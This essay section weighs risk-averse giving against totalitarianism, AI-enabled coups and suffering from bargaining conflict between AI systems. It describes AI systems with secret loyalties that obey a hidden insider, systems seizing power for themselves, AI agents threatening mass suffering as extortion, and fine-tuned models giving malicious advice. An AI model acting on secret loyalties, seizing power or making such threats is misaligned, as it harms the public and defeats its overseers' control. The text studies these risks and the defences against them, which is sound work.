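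The limit is still hard to apply. Nobody can check that a project doesn't increase the risk of astronomical suffering, since even a small local hospital changes who is born and what they later do. One reply is that such effects are as likely to be good as bad, whereas work to prevent extinction is known to raise the chance of every long future. But people left unprotected from a pandemic also face a grave risk they have not agreed to. If a government withheld vaccines to spare possible victims in the distant future, it would owe an explanation to everyone it left unprotected.

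Risk aversion does not imply Knutsson's view. A risk-averse agent weighs outcomes and has no special rule about consent or who benefits. She can approve of work to prevent extinction if it is likely enough to lead to utopia, even though the happy people and the possible victims would be different people. To accept Knutsson's limit, she would also need a moral principle about imposing risks.

### Disasters that leave survivors

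Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a severe epidemic is far more likely to cause a global catastrophe, meaning hundreds of millions of deaths and the collapse of society, than to kill everyone. Peter Wildeford makes the related point, in the online *Discussion Thread* (2025) of a debate on extinction risk, that human extinction is very hard to bring about, so much of the policy work on catastrophes deals with many threats that fall short of it.

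Such a catastrophe could change the distant future even if humanity recovered. Survivors competing for scarce resources might rush to develop dangerous technology. They might also lose the institutions and attitudes that now protect minorities and restrain governments. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that recent social progress is historically unusual. Nobody understands its causes well, so nobody can be confident that it would resume. They roughly estimate that preventing these catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction.

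Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite the researcher Paul Christiano, who is less worried because he thinks a civilisation that rebuilt itself would recover most of what humanity could have achieved. A collapse might even make the worst futures less likely, because astronomical suffering probably requires advanced technology, and some damaged societies would never develop it. But a catastrophe could also destroy trust between countries without slowing technology much, which looks especially dangerous.

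Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a pandemic that causes a global catastrophe but not extinction, and that the programme cuts both this chance and the chance of extinction by the same proportion, one thousandth. By making survival more likely, the programme raises the probability of the miserable future by about one part in 100,000. If such a catastrophe would make a miserable future about 10 per cent more likely, the programme cancels that increase by making the catastrophe less likely. In Pettigrew's model, it is then worth funding even for an extremely cautious donor.

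Conversely, if a catastrophe would make a miserable future 10 per cent less likely by setting technology back, the programme increases the risk of misery about twice as much as it would through survival alone. A risk-averse agent can accept this reply, which matters more to her than to others because it concerns the worst outcome, but only if she has reason to think that catastrophes make later societies worse. The history of societies under extreme stress gives some support for this, though no past disaster has been on this scale.

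Even if she believes it, she should ask whether survival work is the best way to act on it. A project focused on the rare disease that could kill everyone may do little about more likely disasters. If she mainly wants to protect institutions and values, she would do better to compare projects by how well they prevent or soften those disasters. She would also look at how a project works, since a disease surveillance system with few legal limits could help a later regime control its citizens. Among projects of similar cost, international agreements on sharing information and supplies would be attractive because they may also build trust between governments.

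### Working with people who have other values

Someone who expects the future to be bad still has reasons not to oppose pandemic prevention. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends that people who focus on suffering compromise with those who want humanity to flourish in space, and work on what could go wrong while others work on survival. It adds that people who are unsure of their values can imagine a parliament in which each moral view they find plausible has some votes. Even if reducing suffering has the most votes, other members will want humanity to keep its options open.

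Donors with different priorities can both gain by cooperating. Suppose one donor values a shelter at 10 and an international agreement on outbreaks at 9, while another, who fears the worst futures, values them at −3 and 2. If the first donor funds the agreement instead of the shelter, she loses 1 and he gains 5. In return, he can move some of his own money to a project that gives her a gain of 2 and him a loss of 1. She ends up 1 better off and he ends up 4 better off, each by their own standard.

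Brauner and Grosse-Holz also agree with their critics more than it seems. They concede that from the most sceptical moral view they consider, targeted work against extinction from causes other than AI probably looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral", and they suggest that people with strongly suffering-focused views do other work to improve the future. Their critics recommend much the same, and do not recommend making extinction more likely. Disruptive or violent attempts to do that would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and could easily lead to a catastrophe with survivors instead of extinction.

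A risk-averse agent can accept the case for cooperation however cautious she is, because it doesn't require her to share anyone else's view of the future. But the gains depend on other people doing something in return, and people are unlikely to reciprocate a small private gift they never hear about. The case also gives her a better reason to tolerate pandemic prevention than to pay for it. With a fixed sum to give, she could support her government's spending on vaccines and still give her own money to a project to prevent the worst futures, if she can find one that works.

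## Preventing a permanent totalitarian state

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh put permanent totalitarianism first in their list of threats that a donor could work on directly, and it is the only kind of worst future with a historical record. The economist Bryan Caplan examines that record in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century fell because they could not last or because their rulers made avoidable mistakes. If such regimes cannot last, a donor concerned with the distant future has little reason to work on preventing them.

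A totalitarian government tries to remake its subjects, whereas an ordinary dictator wants obedience. Caplan uses the historian Richard Pipes's checklist for totalitarianism: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. By Caplan's count, governments of this kind killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

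### Why past regimes ended

In *1984*, George Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms, or the rulers lose confidence in themselves. Caplan finds that conquest and lost confidence explain most of the actual cases.

Conquest ended Nazi Germany. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so he could probably have ruled for life if he had avoided a world war. Revolt posed little threat to totalitarian rulers. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

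The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because their founders' successors did not want to continue the founders' policies. Khrushchev kept Stalin's system but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. By 1985 the party had few reliable veterans of the Stalin years left, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his modest reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death and moved towards a market economy. Caplan thinks stricter rulers could have prevented both changes, because the Politburo could have considered only hardliners and Mao could have had Deng killed.

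Successors lost faith partly because senior officials travelled and saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow ideas and falls behind until its rivals can easily remove it. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian government would be much more stable if there were no free country to compare it with or to overtake it. It could govern the whole world, or share it with a few similar states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

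This reading is reasonable, but it rests on very little evidence. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. The record supports his claim that these regimes could have lasted longer, but none survived a century.

### How technology could make a regime permanent

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would keep a regime in power. Stalin's successors kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the danger to them came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might screen sceptics out of the party, drugs or genetic engineering might make people docile, and longer lives might remove the need for a successor. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition.

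Caplan's chapter predates today's AI, which could make a dictator less vulnerable to defection. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. If machines do this work, a dictator needs far fewer people's cooperation. Software that reads officials' private messages might also find some of the secret sceptics Caplan thought surveillance would miss.

| What threatened past regimes | What could remove the threat | What the regime would still need |
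|---|---|---|
| Succession | Longer lives for leaders, or AI systems that keep pursuing a dead leader's goals | Goals that do not drift over time |
| Defection by officials and soldiers | Automated police, armies and administration; tests for disloyalty | Machines that obey reliably |
| Outside rivals | World government, or an overwhelming military lead | No new rival, including through secession |
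| Popular revolt | Automated surveillance and force; drugs or genetic engineering | Control of weapons and of the economy |

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, contains the most detailed argument that such a regime could last. Lock-in means that a society's values or institutions become so stable that later generations cannot change them. Digital information can be copied exactly and checked for errors, so a detailed record of a ruler's goals need not decay. AI systems as capable as people could apply the record to new situations, and their controllers could compare each system with stored copies and reset any whose goals had drifted. Copies in many places would survive local disasters. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the three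 argue, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

The report assumes that developers can build such systems and make them pursue their intended goals, so success in AI alignment could also help a tyrant. It argues that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely. The blog Cold Takes had relied on the idea in a series on why this century may matter more than any other. Its post *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that case and calls the blog's own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

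A dystopia could also become permanent without a tyrant. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord distinguishes dystopias that a small group enforces, those that nearly everyone wants because of a mistaken ideology, and those that nobody wants but nobody can escape, because anyone who acted differently alone would be worse off. Removing a would-be dictator prevents only the first kind.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

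Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, as unions like the European Union slowly expand and merge. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that one country might instead make a breakthrough in a field like AI and subdue the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before that country could reorder world politics.

Later work on AI makes Bostrom's route more plausible. If a country with 20 per cent of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would produce 90 per cent of world output in about 15 years, even if its rivals knew exactly how it grew so fast. These growth rates are only illustrative. In the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discusses whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world in this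 way, and whether a single company could dominate the world economy.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take over a state:

- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. He no longer needs the consent of people who might refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains its systems to serve him while they appear to serve their users. Governments and armies adopt the systems, and he can turn them against their owners.
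- **Exclusive access.** A few people control systems far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking or strategy, and use them before others catch up.

In each case the plotters need fewer accomplices than in any earlier coup, which weakens the main protection against coups. A coup in one country would still leave outside rivals, which Caplan considers the best safeguard against lasting tyranny. It would threaten the whole future only if that country already dominated the others or went on to do so.

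Hadshar also warns that a small elite could gradually gain practical control of political and economic decisions worldwide without a coup. This could result from extreme inequality and from AI that makes it harder for the public to understand what is happening. Nobody would have to break a law, so safeguards against coups might never apply.

### What the probability estimates rest on

In 2008 Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years and lasts for a thousand years or more at 5 per cent. He also gave conditional figures:

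| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan calls his estimates guesswork, and says he gives numbers because they make disagreements clearer. They also let readers check whether his views are consistent. He writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means a chance of at least one half, his 25 per cent risk of totalitarianism under a world government implies an overall risk of at least 12.5 per cent. For the overall risk to be 5 per cent, as he estimates, the chance of a single world government would have to be no more than about 20 per cent.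 In a 2008 Econlib post, he repeated the 5 per cent estimate and said that world totalitarianism was probably more likely than most people think.

*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that Davidson puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at 10 per cent over the next 30 years. This is not an estimate of the chance of permanent totalitarianism, because it includes coups whose regimes would not control the world or last. Most coups in history have produced governments that fell within decades. No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the estimate also can't be based on past frequency. Ord gives probabilities for most of the risks in his book but no separate figure for dystopia.

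Even so, these guesses are useful for comparison with Pettigrew's model, which gives the long miserable future a probability of one in ten million. If Caplan is right about the 5 per cent, Pettigrew's figure implies that only one thousand-year tyranny in 500,000 would become a billion years of misery. If one in 5,000 did, the miserable future would be as likely as the long happy one. In the model, even a risk-neutral donor would then do almost no expected good by making survival more likely. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth, so a donor should not treat Pettigrew's figure as a cautious upper limit.

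### When permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction

Caplan says only that an eternity of totalitarianism would perhaps be worse than extinction, citing a passage from *1984* in which a torturer promises a world that grows more and more merciless. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe because it destroys humanity's potential. That makes it far worse than a free future but not necessarily worse than extinction, because a free future could be so good that a society might lose almost all of its potential and still be better than nothing.

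How long a regime lasts also matters. Someone who expects humanity to last a billion years, almost all of them good, should consider extinction much worse than even a horrifying thousand-year regime, which would take up a millionth of that time. Caplan's 5 per cent includes regimes of that length, so only part of it is the risk of a permanent one.

Whether a totalitarian regime that never ends is worse than extinction depends mostly on how ordinary subjects live. Suppose a year in the regime's camps is worth −1, as bad as a year of the best life is good, and a year outside them is worth 0.1. The regime is then worse than extinction only if more than one person in eleven is in the camps. If a year outside is worth 0.5, it takes more than one in three. But if ordinary life is even slightly worse than nothing, the regime is worse than extinction even without camps.

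A permanent regime might not need many camps. Caplan thinks only a small fraction of past regimes' brutality was necessary for holding power, and most of it served to force people to change. Drugs or genetic engineering that made people docile, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, would make that force unnecessary. The technologies that would best keep a regime stable would therefore tend to make it less violent. People might have little freedom, art or knowledge, and someone who cares mainly about those goods could still judge such a world worthless. But on most views that add up happiness and suffering, it would be better than extinction.

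The exception is a ruler who wants people to suffer or does not care whether they do. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic traits are unusually likely to seek power and abuse it, citing Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. If such a person's goals became permanent, cruelty could continue long after it had stopped being useful. So for a risk-averse agent, the character of those who might gain lasting power matters as much as the chance that somebody does.

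### World government and global surveillance

Some measures that might prevent extinction would make lasting tyranny easier. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home from cheap materials. If enough people could make one, a few would, and ordinary policing would be too late to stop them.

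Bostrom's remedies for the worst cases are preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state. He imagines everyone wearing a device that streams video and sound to monitoring stations. He does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he accepts that these measures would create a risk of tyranny. "The Case for Tyranny" (Huemer 2020) makes the more general point that almost any technology powerful enough to do great good can do great harm in the wrong hands.

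Caplan worries more that exaggerated fears of doom could justify a world government. Movements that believed humanity faced a grave danger requiring great sacrifice have produced totalitarian regimes. He accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without drastic action, but thinks the historical record supports moderation and even inaction. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that nobody could leave a world government. People harmed by a national government can sometimes emigrate, which limits what it can do to them. A world government would face no such limit, and voters would know even less about what it was doing than they know about their own governments.

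A risk-neutral and a risk-averse agent can disagree about such a measure even if they agree on every probability. Suppose the terrible future in the three-future example is now a permanent tyranny worth −100, and an international inspectorate with the right to search any laboratory cuts the chance of extinction by five percentage points. If those points were split between the other two futures in their existing ratio, the tyranny would become 0.8 points more likely. But the inspectorate also gives a future tyrant a ready-made tool, which moves another 1.2 points from the good future to the tyranny.

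| | No inspectorate | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Good, free future (100) | 50% | 53% |
| Extinction (0) | 40% | 35% |
| Permanent tyranny (−100) | 10% | 12% |
| Expected utility | 40 | 41 |
| REU with r(x) = x² | 6 | 5.5 |

The risk-neutral agent supports the inspectorate and the risk-averse agent opposes it. The risk-neutral agent would accept an increase of up to about 1.7 percentage points in the probability of tyranny from the inspectorate itself, compared with only about 1.0 for the risk-averse agent. If both value tyranny at 10 instead of −100, extinction becomes the worst outcome and both support the inspectorate, which raises expected utility from 51 to 54.2 and REU from 26.1 to 29.5.

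We can do the same for a full world government using Caplan's estimates of the chance of a lasting tyranny, which are 25 per cent with one country and 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall. We assume, very generously, that a world government would eliminate all risk of extinction. We also assume that any tyranny would be permanent. The table gives the smallest chance of extinction under separate countries at which a world government would be worth having.

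| Value of permanent tyranny | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-averse agent, r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 50% | 65% |
| Equally likely to be −100 or 50 | 31% | 34% |
| 0, the same as extinction | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 12% | 12% |

Risk aversion matters a good deal in the first row and hardly at all in the last two. In the second row, the agent does not know whether the regime would be worse than extinction, but she can still apply REU by treating the two possibilities as separate outcomes.

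An actual world government would not eliminate every danger. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, so their rulers miss approaching disasters, as Stalin did when he ignored the signs that Hitler was about to invade. If a world government removed only half the risk of extinction, the risk-neutral agent in the first row would want one only if that risk were above about 67 per cent. The risk-averse agent would refuse it even if humanity were otherwise certain to die out. Some readers will think this refusal is too cautious, and it is a reason to doubt either the exponent of 2 or the value of −100.

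The conflict is milder for measures that leave countries independent. Each government could inspect its own laboratories under a shared treaty, as states already do for some weapons. By Caplan's estimates, almost all of the danger comes from political unification, so the choice between a treaty and a central authority would matter more than the amount of inspection under either. But his doubts about surveillance may be out of date, and independent governments with perfect surveillance of their own citizens could still become tyrannies.

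### Preventing tyranny without a new danger

To prevent AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that companies train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and that governments demand the same of the systems their armies use. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties in these systems, and several bodies would share access to the most capable ones so that no one person could use them alone. The Future of Life Institute interview also covers monitoring how people use AI systems, and using AI to strengthen checks and balances, for example by helping a legislature scrutinise the executive.

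Auditing is the hardest part, because a system with a secret loyalty can behave perfectly until a particular person gives an order or a particular event occurs, so ordinary testing may never reveal it. Auditors would need to inspect how the developers trained the system, which companies prefer to keep private. A rule against helping with coups also requires somebody to decide what counts as a coup. This is difficult because governments will want soldiers, human or artificial, to obey orders in a real emergency, and a leader who plans to stay in power will claim that there is an emergency.

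Caplan would leave genetic and medical technology to individuals and keep it away from governments, because parents would choose many different traits for their children, while a government might choose docility. He also favours free trade without political union, and more public teaching about how totalitarian regimes arose. He does not want to block technologies such as life extension, because he thinks it would be madness to force everyone to die of old age to avert a small risk of tyranny centuries from now.

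Althaus and Baumann focus on who reaches power. They recommend research on measures of malevolent traits that a manipulative person could not fake, and better public understanding of the warning signs. They think parties, companies and armies could then screen candidates for powerful positions. But Caplan fears that a party could use a similar test to find sceptics, and whoever ran the tests would have great power over who could govern. Publishing the method and letting rival institutions run the tests would reduce that danger.

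All these measures disperse power, which creates other risks. If many groups have systems that can design weapons, any group may misuse them, and rival states may race each other or go to war. Suppose each holder of a dangerous technology has an independent 1 per cent chance of using it to cause human extinction. The chance of extinction is then 9.6 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with a hundred. Suppose also that a single holder would never cause extinction but would have a 10 per cent chance of imposing a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny is worth −100, a risk-neutral agent prefers dispersal with up to 22 holders, and a risk-averse agent (r(x) = x²) with up to 23. If it is worth 50, the limits are five for the risk-neutral agent and four for the risk-averse one. The limit depends far more on how bad the tyranny would be than on the agent's attitude to risk.

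So a cautious donor should probably begin with checks that do not spread dangerous capabilities. A company can let outsiders audit its AI systems, and require several people to approve the most sensitive uses, without giving the systems to anyone else. These checks may also reduce the risk that AI systems themselves take over. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people attempting such a coup would have to rely on AI systems to seize power, and could hardly use other people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems had goals of their own, they could then take power for themselves. Donors who fear extinction from AI and donors who fear tyranny would therefore both want to stop the attempt.

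Little money goes to any of this. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts spending on somewhat related problems at very roughly $10 million to $100 million. 80,000 Hours knows of nobody who works only on stable totalitarianism. It also says that progress looks hard, because most past regimes fell to war, resistance or failed succession, which individuals can seldom influence. Because the area is neglected, the first useful projects are more likely to still be unfunded, but no project has a track record that a donor could use to judge whether it would reduce the risk by as much as she needs.

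## Preventing mass suffering caused by conflict between AI systems

A permanent tyranny requires one group to defeat all its rivals. If no group wins, powerful AI systems with opposed goals might share the future and have to bargain over it. If the bargaining fails, they could do terrible harm, and some of the victims could be minds that one side created only to hurt the other.

The typology in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* has three kinds of s-risk, which differ in their cause:

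- **Incidental.** Somebody causes suffering as a side effect. A civilisation settling space might simulate evolution on other planets in fine detail, to predict what rivals it could meet, and the simulated animals might feel hunger and pain.
- **Agential.** Somebody causes suffering on purpose. A dictator with advanced technology might punish rule-breakers far more harshly than deterrence requires, as a display of power.
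- **Natural.** Nobody causes the suffering. Animals on other planets may endure predation and disease, as wild animals do on Earth, and civilisations able to help them may prefer to leave nature alone.

Conflict between AI systems is an agential risk, but none of the systems has to want suffering for its own sake. Each may threaten to cause it as a tactic, just as a kidnapper may threaten a hostage only to get the ransom.

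### How a threat can lead to something worse than extinction

If one AI system cares about conscious beings and another cares only about gaining territory and energy, the second can threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the first gives way. In a 2016 paper, the Center on Long-Term Risk described the compassionate system as the one vulnerable to this kind of extortion.

A threat to cause mass suffering can be more useful than a threat to kill everyone. Suppose a compassionate AI system protects a future worth 100 and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other side will carry out its threat if refused. The system would give up as much as 20 to avoid extinction, worth 0, and as much as 40 to avoid a future of mass suffering, worth −100. If both threats take the same resources to carry out, the threatener gains more by threatening mass suffering.

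Rational opponents should usually be able to avoid all this, since fighting wastes resources they could divide. The guide takes the reasons political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for why states still go to war and applies them to AI systems. One of these reasons is private information. Suppose systems A and B contest resources worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If they are equally strong, each expects 30 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

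But B may not know how strong A is. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that A is strong enough to win four fights in five, in which case A expects 60 from a fight and will refuse anything less. If B offers 60, it is sure of peace and keeps 40. If it offers 30, a weak A accepts and a strong A fights, and B gets 70 three times in four and nothing otherwise, an average of 52.5. So B makes the low offer and takes a 25 per cent risk of war. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same claim.

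Two sides may also fight because they cannot commit to a deal. If A will be much stronger in ten years, B may prefer to fight now, whatever A promises. AI systems might be better than states at making binding promises, for example by handing decisions to a program that the other side can inspect. But as Anthony DiGiovanni explains in the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), this ability can also cause conflict. Two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource before either can check what the other has done, so that no division could satisfy both.

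Each system could promise to lower its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni doubts that this would solve the problem, because a rival that knows about the promise can exploit it by demanding more. Threats have the same difficulty. The surest way to make a threat believable is to make it automatic, but then a failed negotiation leads to the threatened harm even though nobody gains from it any longer.

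### Making threats harmless

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies bargaining methods that AI systems with different ideas of fairness might both accept, and ways for them to reveal private information, so that neither gambles on the other being weak. It also favours coordination between AI companies, because systems they train separately may learn incompatible bargaining standards. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Baumann's arguments about s-risks, focuses less on the technology and has studied political reforms that could make compromise and international cooperation more likely, such as reducing polarisation.

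The most distinctive proposal, the surrogate goal, aims to redirect a threat towards something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a commercial example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent make such decisions for him, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, and carrying out the threat still costs her $100, but Bob loses nothing if she does.

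Applied to an s-risk, the same idea would make a compassionate AI system care about some harmless waste of a rival's resources as much as about the torture of simulated people. Suppose a rival demands 30 from a future worth 100 and threatens to turn it into one worth −100. To discourage threats, the system refuses 30% of the time, and the rival always carries out the threat when refused. The system's expected utility is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × (−100) = 19. With a surrogate goal, a refusal leads only to the harmless waste and leaves the future at 100, so expected utility rises to 79. For a risk-averse agent with r(x) = x², the risk-weighted value rises from −16.7 to 72.7. This agent gains about one and a half times as much as the risk-neutral one because the surrogate goal removes the worst outcome.

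This works only if the rival believes the system cares about the substitute. The rival also needs a reason to switch, since it gains nothing if both threats take the same resources and work equally well. DiGiovanni suggests that the target could be as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to a real one that takes the threatener slightly more resources.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Another kind limits the damage when negotiations fail. In DiGiovanni's example, two systems are deciding which values to build into a more powerful successor. One demands half of the influence, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Even if they disagree about what would be fair, they can keep these demands and agree that, if negotiations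 fail, they will fight for control without the device.

AI systems may still refuse an agreement to make conflict less harmful. Each side may be tempted to demand more if conflict would do less harm, and may expect the other to do the same. They might also prefer different agreements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and two colleagues showed in 2024 that agents will all choose the same improvement under certain conditions. One is that agents can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. Whether future AI systems could do that is unknown.

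### The first experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its business directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers collected 20 answers for each scenario and compared how often a model gave in to each kind of threat.

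They tried three main methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on 32 others. The third split the task into three steps, each with a separate prompt. The model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the equivalent real threat, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

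Fine-tuning matched the responses to real threats most closely, with the three-step method a close second. Both did much better than the simple prompt. The tests also included 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning although nobody had made a threat, since an agent that used resources to do this would have acquired an unwanted goal. The three-step method changed the probability of intervening by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and the simple prompt changed it by more than 10 when models answered without first reasoning in writing.

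The results show that a developer can produce the intended response in simple cases, and that a prompt alone is a poor way to do it. They are weaker evidence about advanced AI systems. The models, which also included Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper appeared, and GPT-3.5 refused so often in the three-step test that the researchers had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as real ones, so the researchers had to write prompts that made the models' behaviour vary enough to test.

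The study also reports squared differences, which do not show whether a model gave in too often or too seldom. The two mistakes have different effects. If Bob's agent resists threats to burn money more than threats of advertisements, Alice will go back to advertisements. If it resists threats to burn money less, she can extort more from Bob than before. No opponent in the study chose between the two threats, so the study could not show whether a surrogate goal would change a threatener's behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

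### AI systems without spite

Some agents would carry out threats even without a strategic reason. The guide warns that training may favour a preference for harming others, either in general or in revenge, and that AI systems may learn vengefulness from human writing. Such preferences also make bargaining more dangerous, because an agent that enjoys revenge has less reason to accept a peaceful settlement.

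Recent experiments show that developers can accidentally make AI models behave maliciously. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code. When asked unrelated questions, the models sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice, and up to 50 per cent of their responses were misaligned. In 2025, Anders Cairns Woodruff found a weaker effect after training GPT-4.1 on harmless expressions of unpopular taste in things like music and architecture. The model gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

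One remedy is to tell a model to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove that instruction afterward. In one test, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told it to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. They also found that the method reduced broader misalignment. But researchers at the Center found in 2026 that prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring the trait back. Training the model on some safe examples under different prompts largely fixed this.

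None of these studies tested whether a malicious model bargains differently, so their relevance to conflict is indirect. But they give researchers something to measure now, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* announced that the center's experimental work would focus on malevolent personas. An AI system without spite could still make and carry out threats for strategic reasons, so this work complements surrogate goals but can't replace them.

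### How likely the worst cases are

The guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. It gives no probability, but says nobody has made a case that s-risks are highly probable. There is no direct evidence of them, and the guide cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point that few agents would aim to cause suffering. But it also argues that the mechanisms that could lead to s-risks have precedents, and that technology could enlarge them. For example, farmers killed about 10 billion land animals a year for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020.

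The 2016 paper argues that people underestimate the total risk because they judge each scenario separately. If there were thirty independent ways for astronomical suffering to occur, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one would be about 3 per cent. But the scenarios are not independent, because most of them need advanced technology in the hands of agents whom nobody else can stop. If that never happens, nearly all of them are ruled out.

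Mass suffering from conflict between AI systems also requires several things to go wrong. Several systems of comparable power must exist, at least one must care about conscious beings, another must threaten to harm those beings, the bargaining must fail, and the threatener must cause suffering on a vast scale. If each of these has a one in ten chance given the ones before it, the probability of all five is one in 100,000. If each has a one in two chance, it is about 3 per cent. Nobody has evidence that clearly rules out either figure.

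Baumann's 2020 list of arguments covers the reasons for and against making s-risks a priority, and probability is only one of them:

| Claim | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| People now can improve the far future | Future beings matter as much as present ones and vastly outnumber them; donors can also save money until better opportunities appear | Later generations may be better placed to solve their own problems, and their decisions will dilute the influence of present ones |
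| Reducing severe suffering deserves priority | Factory farming grew rapidly, and people may treat artificial minds in a similar way | Technology makes it easier to get what people want without causing suffering, and few people want to do harm |
| The worst cases deserve most attention | Present suffering is tiny compared with what a very bad future could contain | Much future suffering may occur in ordinary futures, and arguments from tiny probabilities can mislead |
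| The work is neglected | Few people do it now | Future people may do it without help |

He also lists biases in both directions. Wishful thinking may lead people to dismiss depressing futures, while an illusion of control may lead those who study them to overestimate their influence. He endorses moderate versions of the main claims and concludes that work on s-risks is valuable but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

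### Does caution make up for a low probability?

The extra weight that a risk-averse donor gives to an unlikely catastrophe has a limit. With r(x) = x^k, the weight on the worst outcome is at most k times its probability. Even with k at Buchak's suggested limit of about 2.6, a terrible future a hundred times less likely than extinction gets at most 2.6 times its original weight.

Suppose the good future, worth 100, has a probability of 59.9 per cent, extinction 40 per cent, and a terrible future worth −100 only 0.1 per cent. For a risk-neutral donor, a 1 per cent relative reduction in the probability of extinction is about 200 times as valuable as the same relative reduction in the probability of the terrible future. For a risk-averse donor with r(x) = x², it is still about 150 times as valuable. Risk aversion made a much larger difference in Pettigrew's model because the long happy future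 was so unlikely. It gives a donor who thinks a good future fairly likely a much weaker reason to prioritize preventing the worst futures.

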